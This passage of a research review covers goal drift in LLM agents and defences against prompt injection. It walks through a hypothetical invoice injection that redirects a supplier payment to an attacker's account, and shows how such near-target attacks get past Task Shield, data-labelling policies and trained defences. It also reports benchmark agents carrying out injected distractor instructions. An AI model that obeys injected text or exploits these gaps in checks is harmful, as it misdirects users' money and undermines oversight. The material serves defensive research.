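| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

Divergence fell by 6% to 12%, and ratings rose by 16% to 27%. But the paper also gives a second set of results, in which divergence falls by up to about 40%. In that set, all the divergences are below 1 and the ratings start above 4. Dongre and colleagues don't reconcile the two sets, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. They also didn't test a neutral message of the same length, which might have helped a little by itself.

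Dongre and colleagues argue that drift settles at a stable level and that reminders lower this level. They fitted a line to the change in divergence from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b D_t$$

The stable level, where the expected change is zero, is $-a/b$. With reminders, it fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B, although the paper's text describes a consistent fall. Dongre and colleagues take the negative slopes as evidence of a force that pulls the model back towards its goal. However, the slope would also be about −1 if divergence varied at random around a fixed average, with each turn independent of the last. The slopes for the 70B model were −1.05 and −1.01, so these fits don't show that anything pulls it back.

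These levels appear to come from a separate writing task, in which a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points of limited length while the user asked for a more conversational tone and then for a personal anecdote. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B exceeded the word limit twice, then kept to it again after a reminder. This counts as a recovery in the experiment because the system prompt made the format mandatory. In ordinary use, a user who asks for a more conversational version probably wants one, and a reminder of the old format would make the answer worse.

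### Choosing what to correct

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared different reminders and timings. Four newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with symptoms of ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations lasted 28 turns. After every four turns, the same four models rated how strongly the latest replies showed the symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 54.

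Some conversations repeated the full description of the student, and others included a two-sentence reminder to stay in character. The text appeared either three times on a fixed schedule or whenever the rating had moved a little over four points from its starting level. In another condition, a monitoring model identified which behaviours had faded or become exaggerated and wrote a specific correction.

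| What the model received | Timing | Average final score | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 7.6 | None |
| Short reminder | Fixed schedule | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | After detected drift | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed schedule | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | After detected drift | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | After detected drift | 18.9 | 87% |

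Average scores started between 26 and 28, so every kind of message slowed the decline but none stopped it. Overall, using monitoring to time a message worked no better than sending the same message on the fixed schedule. Monitoring also didn't reduce the number of messages, since it typically triggered four or five per conversation. Leins and colleagues point out that a monitor of this kind reacts only after the model has drifted.

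The benefit of a reminder also seems to wear off quickly. Each reminder was visible to the model only for its next reply. On the fixed schedule, scores changed by less than a point over intervals with a reminder and fell by about five points over intervals without one. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the intervals without reminders include the steep early decline before the first one. Still, it suggests that an agent about to make a payment would benefit more from a reminder at that moment than from one twenty steps earlier.

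The 87% is impressive but hard to interpret. The monitoring model received ratings on the same questionnaire that Leins and colleagues used to measure success, so its corrections may partly have steered the other model toward higher scores. Those corrections also used information about the recent conversation that the other messages lacked, and the study did not test specific corrections on a fixed schedule.

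Specific corrections may still work better than restating the full description, though. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work in which models gradually drifted out of character in open conversation but still gave answers that fitted the character when asked about it directly. Restating the full description gives such a model no new information, while a correction specifies what to do differently. The same may apply to agents that state the right goal but fail to act on it.

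Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, tested corrections on agents doing actual tasks. A separate steering model received a search agent's goal and latest steps, decided whether to intervene, and if so wrote guidance. Without special training, the steering model raised the agent's average score on seven question-answering benchmarks from 42.7 to 44.5. After reinforcement learning, it raised the score to 49.4 with about one intervention per task.

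The trained steering model gained the most per intervention when it intervened rarely, so it seems to have learned when to intervene. The timing result from Leins and colleagues may therefore be due more to their simple threshold than to a general limit of monitoring. But the steering model was also stronger than the search agent, so some of the gain may have come from better ideas about how to search.

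Poor corrections can make performance worse. In a team of five agents with different roles, the untrained steering model cut the average score by 7.1 points when it intervened every time one agent passed work to another, and the number of turns per task rose from 9.2 to 24.1. After training, the model raised the average score by 5.3 points when it intervened at every handoff.

Stronger agents may need little reminding of their goal. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) followed coding agents that built browser games over several hours, around a thousand model calls and several context compactions. None of the set-ups drifted from the goal. When agents departed from their first plan, it was nearly always for work that still served the goal, typically additions approved after they wrote the plan. Reminding them of the first plan could have pulled them away from what the user now wanted.

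In *From Plan to Action* (2026), researchers repeated a plan every five steps to agents repairing software. DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely, which is an improvement only while the plan is right, and the other models followed it about as closely as before.

### When the user changes the instruction

Repeating the original instruction can also be a mistake, because users change their minds. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies "intent drift", in which requirements that the user has replaced or withdrawn still influence the result. Its benchmark, IntentFlux, turns tasks that already have graders, such as programming problems and database queries, into conversations. The user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements, then asks for the final answer without summarising which ones still apply. The benchmark includes a withdrawn requirement only if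 obeying it would change the grade.

Eight models did much worse on these conversations than when they received the same final task in one message. In the hardest version, the share of fully correct answers fell by 34 to 45 percentage points, including a drop from 59% to 18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Harder conversations were also longer, so Zhang and colleagues added a control of matching length. In the control, the user stated the whole task in the first message and then kept confirming that nothing had changed. Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 in the control and 0.469 when the requirements changed, so length alone accounts for about 14% of the loss. Mathematics was an exception, where the control scored as badly as conversations with changing requirements, but there were only 21 mathematics tasks.

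The control gives the model every requirement at the start, whereas the changing conversations also reveal some requirements gradually. Gradual disclosure can cause errors even if the user never withdraws anything, so the control doesn't show that outdated requirements caused all the remaining errors.

Zhang and colleagues built StateForge to fix this problem. After each user message, it updates a list of the current requirements and removes any conclusions that depended on requirements the user has dropped. It then places the list just before the user's latest message. The table shows average scores for Qwen3.5-122B on conversations of medium difficulty.

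| What the model worked from | Score |
|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.367 |
| A rolling summary of the conversation | 0.354 |
| A compacted conversation | 0.392 |
| The conversation and StateForge's list | 0.467 |
| The conversation and a correct list of final requirements | 0.549 |
| The final task in one message | 0.778 |

(The starting score is lower than the 0.469 in the length test, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain why, so only comparisons within each test are safe.)

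In the last two rows, the model did far worse with a perfectly accurate reminder than when it started afresh with the same requirements. Something in the old conversation kept interfering, perhaps the withdrawn requirements or work the model had based on them, and a reminder doesn't remove that text. If an agent doesn't need its history, giving the current instruction to a fresh copy of the model might work better than any reminder.

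StateForge's advantage may also come more from having any recent recap than from its careful list. Zhang and colleagues separately compared StateForge with a plain recap that used as many model calls. The plain recap scored 0.441 and StateForge scored 0.428, a difference too small to be meaningful.

A restatement from the user worked better in a test with tools. Across 100 tasks, such as arranging deliveries, changing requirements lowered Qwen3.5-122B's partial-credit score from 0.697 to 0.594. When the simulated user restated the final request in the closing turns, the score was 0.720. But the agent completed 19% of tasks perfectly in all three conditions, so the restatement improved only the partly successful results.

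The software should therefore keep the stored instruction up to date and restate the latest version. Updating it creates a security problem that the study didn't cover. If the software also accepts changes from emails or web pages, an attacker can write "the user now wants the new account" and have the software repeat it as the user's wish. Only messages from the user, or from somebody with authority over the task, should change the stored instruction.

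### Repeating the request as a defence against attacks

None of these drift experiments included an attacker, but repeating the user's request is also an older defence against prompt injection. The software repeats the request after each tool result to reinforce what the user wanted. This is commonly called prompt sandwiching, because the untrusted text ends up between two copies of the request. Debenedetti and colleagues included it in AgentDojo in 2024, and *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) still uses it as a baseline.

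Injections often work better near the end of a text, so it makes sense to repeat the original request after that text, a defense called prompt sandwiching. The attacker's instruction is then no longer the last one the model reads before acting. But attackers can adapt. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated attacker that rewrites its text using only information about which earlier attempts succeeded. When *ROPE* (2026) tested prompt sandwiching against this attacker in August 2026, the attacks still often succeeded.

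Ma and colleagues tested a different defence, a "reminder" before each tool result that tells the agent not to carry out any instructions in that result. Against their adaptive attacker, it reduced the attack success rate from 52.4% to 40.4% for GPT-4o-mini and from 16.5% to 5.9% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate was only 1.8% even without the reminder. Because the reminder doesn't repeat the original request, these figures don't show what effect repeating it would have.

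The same tests suggest that repeating the user's request would help least when the request tells the agent to do whatever an outside text says, because repeating it sends the agent back to the text that contains the attack. With the warning in place, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 24% of the time when the request specified the action and all its details. The rate was 47% when details such as the payee had to come from outside text, and 63% when the request told the agent to do whatever the text said, though the last figure covers only 24 cases.

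Near-target injections exploit the same weakness. Gong and colleagues ran their agents with no added defence during the task, so their results don't show whether repeating the request would have helped. In their language tasks, a system message did mark the retrieved documents as untrusted, but near-target attacks still often succeeded, so a general warning isn't enough.

Researchers could extend this benchmark by running each attack with the original request repeated after the tool result, with a neutral sentence of the same length there instead, and with nothing added. Repeating the request should reduce the success of attacks unrelated to the task more than the neutral sentence does. If it had little effect on attacks whose goals are close to the task, that would support the idea that models accept those attacks as information about the task.

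### Reminding the Brightwell agent

Suppose the software repeats the bookkeeper's request, to pay the latest Brightwell invoice using the account on file, just before every action that changes something. If the invoice tells the agent to change the bank password, the reminder makes it obvious that the request doesn't call for this. The same should be true of an instruction to send a separate gift to a staff fund.

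The changed account number is harder to catch. An agent about to send £480 to the account ending in 7731 believes it is paying the latest invoice from Brightwell Paper. The request refers to "the account on file" without giving the number, so an agent that has just read that Brightwell has new bank details may take 7731 to be that account. Repeating the request doesn't correct this false belief. The agent has to reopen the supplier's record and notice that the account listed there ends in 1220, not 7731.

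A more useful reminder would combine the request with a check: "Pay the latest invoice using the account on file. Look that account up now, and stop if it differs from the one in your payment." If the supplier database is down, the agent should stop and ask the bookkeeper. If the bookkeeper had written only "pay the latest invoice", repeating those words wouldn't have directed the agent to the right record.

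In the version with a deadline, repeating the request word for word would also repeat the warning about the noon deadline. The software could omit the warning, for the same reason as keeping pressure away from the model that makes the plan. But a person or program would then have to decide which of the user's words to drop, and might drop a limit the user set along with the urgent wording.

The bookkeeper might also write halfway through the task that Brightwell really has changed banks, and give the new account number. A reminder based on the first request would then push the agent towards the old account. The software should update the stored instruction in this case, but not when the same news appears on the invoice. The two messages may be identical, so the software has to track who sent each one.

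## Checking actions against the user's request

A reminder helps only if the agent compares its next step with the request and notices that they differ. Defences that don't rely on the agent noticing include using a second model to check each step, restricting what the software will do with untrusted data, and training the model beforehand to disregard injected instructions. All of these can stop most instructions unrelated to the task. Instructions that fit the task are harder to stop, and few researchers have tested these defences against them. Removing suspicious text can also make an agent less useful, because agents often need some of what strangers write.

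### Does this step serve the user?

Jia, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Task Shield*, built a checker that asks whether a step helps the user, not whether it looks harmful. The checker is itself a language model. It lists the tasks in the user's messages, then extracts every instruction from the agent's messages, its proposed tool calls and the tool results. It scores from 0 to 1 how much each instruction contributes to each of the user's tasks, and adds up the scores:

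$$S(e) = \sum_{t \in T_u} s(e, t)$$

Here $e$ is the instruction, $T_u$ is the set of the user's tasks and $s(e,t)$ is its score for task $t$. If the total is zero, Task Shield treats the instruction as misaligned. It blocks misaligned tool calls and sends the agent a warning that restates the user's tasks. If the instruction came from a tool result, the agent still receives the result, with the warning attached.

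Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on GPT-4o with AgentDojo. It cut the success rate of the strongest of three attacks from 47.7% to 2.1%. The agent also completed 69.8% of the user's tasks under that attack, up from 50.1%, since it was diverted less often. The two weaker attacks rarely worked even without the defence, and with these, task completion barely changed overall. In travel tasks, however, completion under one of them fell from 77.1% to 70.7%, perhaps because the checker blocked some legitimate steps. Each task ran only once, so the drop could also be due to chance.

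Most of the attacks that still worked were in banking, where 6.3% succeeded, compared with at most 1.4% in the other three areas. A payment to an attacker may be easier to mistake for part of a banking task, but the results don't show whether that was the reason.

The Brightwell invoice shows how an instruction that fits the task could get past Task Shield. The bookkeeper's request contains two tasks: pay the latest invoice and use the account on file. A request for a new bank password contributes to neither, so it scores zero and Task Shield blocks it. For the line asking for payment to the account ending in 7731, the checker might give 0.8 for helping to pay the invoice and 0 for using the account on file (these scores are invented). Only a total of zero counts as misaligned, so the payment goes ahead. An instruction that helps with one task can therefore pass even if it violates the other.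 A careful checker might notice the conflict and give two zeros, but the rule doesn't require it to look up the account.

The same problem arises when the user leaves the details to a document. In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to complete a to-do list that includes paying the electricity bill. Paying the bill serves the user's goal because it is on the list, but so would any other payment an attacker managed to add.

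### Fixing the plan and tracking the data

A stricter approach keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes several such systems, which build on a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. In this pattern, the software stores untrusted tool results in variables. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool without seeing its contents, and a separate, isolated model does any reading the task requires. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, the plan can't depend on what the tools return. FIDES, a related system, lets the planner open a variable but then limits what the planner may do.

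These systems also label each piece of data as trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from both kinds is untrusted. The software allows a tool call only if

$$\ell \sqsubseteq \pi_f \quad \text{and} \quad \ell_i \sqsubseteq \pi_i \ \text{ for every argument } i$$

Here $\ell$ is the label of the context in which the model decided to make the call, $\ell_i$ is the label of argument $i$ (such as the payee or the amount), and each $\pi$ is the lowest level of trust the policy accepts. The symbol $\sqsubseteq$ means "at least as trusted as". If the labels and policies are right, untrusted text, however persuasive, can't cause an action that the policy reserves for trusted decisions.

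This reliably stops unrelated instructions, because a planner that never reads the line about the bank password can't act on it. That holds whether the agent is at step 2 or step 15, and whether or not the payment is due by noon. Even if COMMITMENT and PRESSURE are both true of the underlying model, they don't help this attack.

Whether a corrupted value can affect the payment depends on the plan. If the plan is to look up the account on file and pay it, the false number on the invoice never reaches the payment. But if the bookkeeper wrote only "pay the latest invoice", the plan may have to take the account number from the invoice. The isolated model reads 7731, and the planner passes it to the payment tool without seeing it. The agent follows its plan and pays the attacker, unless the policy requires a trusted payee, in which case the software blocks the payment or asks the bookkeeper. It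 would do the same with a correct account number from the invoice, because the label records only where a value came from.

The Spotify payment in NTBench has the same difficulty. If a model reads all the recent transactions to find the usual amount, the software treats its answer as untrusted, whether it is the correct 50.0 or the attacker's 51.0. Finer labels could help by letting the software trust the amounts that the bank recorded but not the subject lines that senders wrote. Ordinary code could then pick out the amount. But somebody would have to write such a rule for each kind of data.

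Fixed plans also rule out tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent reads. Kolluri and colleagues say that systems of this kind reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They consider the usual comparison unfair, because in practice an agent without these protections needs a person to approve every consequential action. Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES but is given the policies in advance and plans around them. Without human help, it beat FIDES by up to 9% on task completion. It also reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

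Prudentia avoids some approvals by asking the user to endorse a whole document, after which the software trusts everything in it. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. This could make a near-target injection more dangerous. A bookkeeper who has to approve a payment to the account ending in 7731 at least sees the false number, but might miss it if she only glances at the invoice before endorsing it. Kolluri and colleagues counted interruptions in runs without attacks and assumed that people would approve the actions, so their results don't measure this risk.

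### Training on near targets

Training changes the model itself, so it adds no checks while the agent works. SecAlign and its successor Meta-SecAlign train a model on documents that contain an injected instruction, making it more likely to give an answer that follows the user and less likely to give one that follows the injection. But the injections come from a fixed set, and many of their answers look nothing like the right one. In one example, the user wants "true" or "false" about a weather forecast, and the injection asks for a multiplication whose answer is 98. A model can learn to reject 98 without learning to reject "true" when the right answer is "false". This fits Meta-SecAlign's results on NTBench, where it resisted nearly all unrelated instructions but followed more than a third of the incorrect near targets on language tasks.

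Gong and colleagues designed LocalAlign, released in May 2026, to close this gap. After a first round of SecAlign-style training, a language model writes new injected instructions whose answers are close to the correct ones but wrong. For the weather question, the injection might ask whether the forecast suggests rain, which turns "true" into "false". LocalAlign then trains hardest on the pairs that the model finds most difficult to separate:

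$$\beta_i = \beta_0 \exp\left(\lambda \tanh\frac{\mu - m_i}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $m_i$ is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the attacker's answer, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these gaps in the current batch. $\beta_i$ sets the strength of training on pair $i$, and a smaller gap gives a larger $\beta_i$. Because the tanh function stays between −1 and 1, it stops a few extreme examples from dominating. $\lambda$ sets how much the strength can vary.

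The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on tests that differ from the training data. The adaptive attacks imitate the markers that separate trusted from untrusted text.

| Model and test | Meta-SecAlign | LocalAlign | Meta-SecAlign, adaptive attack | LocalAlign, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, questions across several documents | 44.0 | 8.0 | 55.0 | 23.0 |
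| Llama 3.1 8B, questions about long documents | 45.0 | 7.0 | 56.0 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tool use | 13.5 | 0.0 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, tool use | 43.5 | 4.6 | 68.2 | 15.7 |

Near targets account for much of the improvement. When Gong and colleagues replaced them with the older kind of training example, the success rate of attacks on Llama rose from 7% to 27% on long documents and from zero to 21.5% on tool use. Searching for the most effective wording of each injection during training might also have worked, but they estimate it would have taken about 32,000 GPU-hours, compared with about five for ordinary fine-tuning.

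LocalAlign scored at most two points lower than Meta-SecAlign on five tests of general ability. Some drops from the original models were larger. With LocalAlign, Llama's score for following instructions fell from 80.3% to 73.9%, and Qwen's score on a difficult knowledge test fell from 56.7% to 49.4%. Most of each drop also appeared with Meta-SecAlign.

These models are small, and only one of the datasets involves tools. The same group released NTBench five months later. It would be the natural test for LocalAlign, but Gong and colleagues didn't include LocalAlign in it. LocalAlign should help against near targets phrased as instructions, but how much is unknown.

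Gong and colleagues train the model only against wrong answers that result from following an injected instruction, so that it still responds to real differences in the data. This training probably helps less against false information, because a plain statement that Brightwell's account ends in 7731 would count as data rather than as an injected instruction.

OpenAI trains an attacker model, GPT-Red, together with a variety of defender models, so the defenders face changing attacks instead of a fixed set of examples. The Hacker News (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-Red earns rewards for successful attacks, and the defenders for resisting them and completing their original tasks. Without the task requirement, a defender could resist every injection by ignoring everything it reads.

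### An agent that ignores everything

In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off with TAB, the Task Alignment Benchmark. They took 89 command-line tasks for agents, such as repairing databases and building old software. They removed necessary details from each request and put them back as a cue somewhere the agent would naturally look, such as a code comment or the output of a command. Next to the cue they placed a distractor, an instruction to do something irrelevant. In one task, the user wants data recovered from a database. The cue is a note that a log file is corrupted and that there are 11 records, and the distractor is an instruction to save the computer's kernel version to a file.

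To make sure the cue was necessary, Mavali and colleagues kept shortening each request until Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't complete the task from the request alone. In a later audit, the model could still solve six of the tasks without the cue, so they excluded these.

They scored each agent with two rates. Cue utilisation ($U$) is how often the agent completed a task after seeing the cue, counting only tasks it could do with the full request. Distraction resistance ($R$) is how often it ignored a distractor it had seen. The overall score is $T = U \times R$, so an agent that obeys everything or ignores everything scores close to zero. The table gives percentages, averaged over three runs.

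| Agent | Original tasks solved | Cue utilisation | Distraction resistance | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73 | 85 | 27 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 | 77 | 94 | 72 |
| GLM-5 | 53 | 66 | 38 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53 | 75 | 12 | 9 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51 | 66 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 45 | 63 | 24 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44 | 64 | 28 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 38 | 57 | 34 | 20 |
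| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 34 | 61 | 45 | 28 |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 31 | 72 | 52 | 37 |

Agents that are equally capable can differ widely in how often they act on distractors. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 solve about the same number of ordinary tasks, but GPT-5.5 carried out nearly three quarters of the distractors it saw and Opus only 6%. In the database task, Opus noted that the extra instruction was "not from the user", while Gemini 3.1 Pro called it a "secondary task" and did it first. Agents usually also finished the user's work, so a benchmark that checked only the final result would have missed the problem.

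Mavali and colleagues used no openly malicious instructions. Most distractors were harmless chores, and a reasonable agent might take a request to record the installed software for a project rule. The low resistance scores therefore don't mean that these agents would send money to a thief.

TAB also provides some new evidence for FIT. A separate test varied how closely the distractor's wording related to the task while keeping its action the same, which is close to the control that FIT needs. MiniMax-M2.7 carried out 12% of unrelated distractors, 32% of those that mentioned the general subject and 50% of those that mentioned the specific work. Qwen-3.6-35B showed the same trend. Tone may have contributed, since in the published example the unrelated version cites a compliance policy and the closest one makes a polite request. Placing a useful cue beside the distractor also raised obedience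 by 9 to 19 percentage points.

Mavali and colleagues then added six defences. Spotlighting marks tool output as data, and RUP repeats the user's request. SIC uses a second model to rewrite tool output without instructions, and halts the run if any seem to remain. PromptArmor looks for injections and masks them, and Firewall cleans tool output based on the user's task. The sixth defence is Task Shield. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of tasks solved and the second is the percentage of runs in which the agent carried out the distractor.

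| Defence | GPT-5.4 mini | MiniMax-M2.7 | Qwen-3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 / 64.6 | 36.0 / 42.2 | 26.8 / 40.4 |
| Spotlighting | 34.1 / 28.4 | 33.7 / 27.4 | 22.3 / 24.5 |
| RUP | 30.2 / 15.1 | 31.1 / 20.6 | 18.6 / 18.3 |
| PromptArmor | 28.4 / 43.2 | 25.8 / 24.1 | 18.8 / 32.2 |
| Firewall | 24.1 / 18.4 | 3.0 / 3.3 | 4.1 / 2.7 |
| SIC | 1.1 / 3.4 | 10.1 / 9.5 | 2.7 / 4.4 |
| Task Shield | 32.5 / 7.2 | 5.1 / 0.2 | 4.6 / 3.5 |

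Every defence reduced both numbers on every model, and Mavali and colleagues conclude that current defences mostly suppress cues and distractors together. The clearest case is SIC, which almost eliminated distractors on GPT-5.4 mini but left the agent solving 1% of the tasks. A filter that removes instructions will also remove those the task needs, such as an instruction to repair a log file in a particular way.

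However, the conclusion is too harsh on the two simplest defences. On GPT-5.4 mini, spotlighting more than halved the distractors and lowered completed work by less than two points. RUP cut the distractors by about three quarters and lowered completed work by about five points. Neither defence removes any text, so the agent can still use the cue. Mavali and colleagues ran the defences only once on GPT-5.4 mini, but the fall in distractors is far too large to be noise. The distractors had nothing to do with the user's goal, so this doesn't show that repeating the request would protect against a changed account number.

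Task Shield did very well on GPT-5.4 mini and very badly on the other two models. Mavali and colleagues attribute this to the checker, which is the same model as the agent and may be poor at judging relevance. With Task Shield or Firewall, the MiniMax and Qwen agents had low distractor rates because they rarely got far enough to see the distractor. They saw the cue and distractor in only about 6% or 7% of runs, compared with about 85% or slightly less without a defence.

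### The developers' own figures

Developers now report very low success rates for injections. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic says Opus 5's biggest improvement in agent safety was in resisting injection during coding, computer use and browsing.

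OpenAI reports direct and indirect attacks separately. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones in August 2026. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October figure for GPT-6 Sol, which implies a 2.87% failure rate on indirect attacks. Google has published less comparable data. VentureBeat found that Google's report on Gemini 3 gave relative improvements but no absolute attack rates.

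The figures above are for slightly older models. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer ones, whose reports include OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) and the Anthropic card that Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

The number of attempts matters as much here as in academic benchmarks. VentureBeat notes that in results Anthropic published in February 2026 for an earlier model, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and was still 57.1% with them.

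None of these headline rates separates instructions that fit the user's task from ones that don't. One of Anthropic's system cards groups its injection tests under main headings for outside red-teaming, a live bug bounty, coding, computer use and browser use. Bounty hunters can write text that suits the task, and probably do, so the tests may include many injections whose wording fits the task, but it is less certain that they include many whose goals fit it. *AutoPI* (2026) describes IPI Arena, the open release of a benchmark that all three developers use in their reports. Each case has a user's task and a set goal for the attacker, and an attack counts only if it achieves that goal, so a payment sent a day late would not count unless someone had chosen that as the goal.

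This could explain why the same models look much weaker on NTBench. At OpenAI's 3.77% success rate, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed about 11% of the time, yet three incorrect near-target attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 32% of AgentDojo cases. For Opus 5, the near-target rate after three attempts was 7.5% on AgentDojo and 16.5% on AgentDyn, compared with Gray Swan's 2.0% after 15. The tests also differ in that NTBench ran GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning off, and many of its targets would do less damage than a typical attacker wants. Developers could resolve much of this uncertainty by reporting results for near-target goals separately, along with how often the agent still completes tasks that depend on what it reads.
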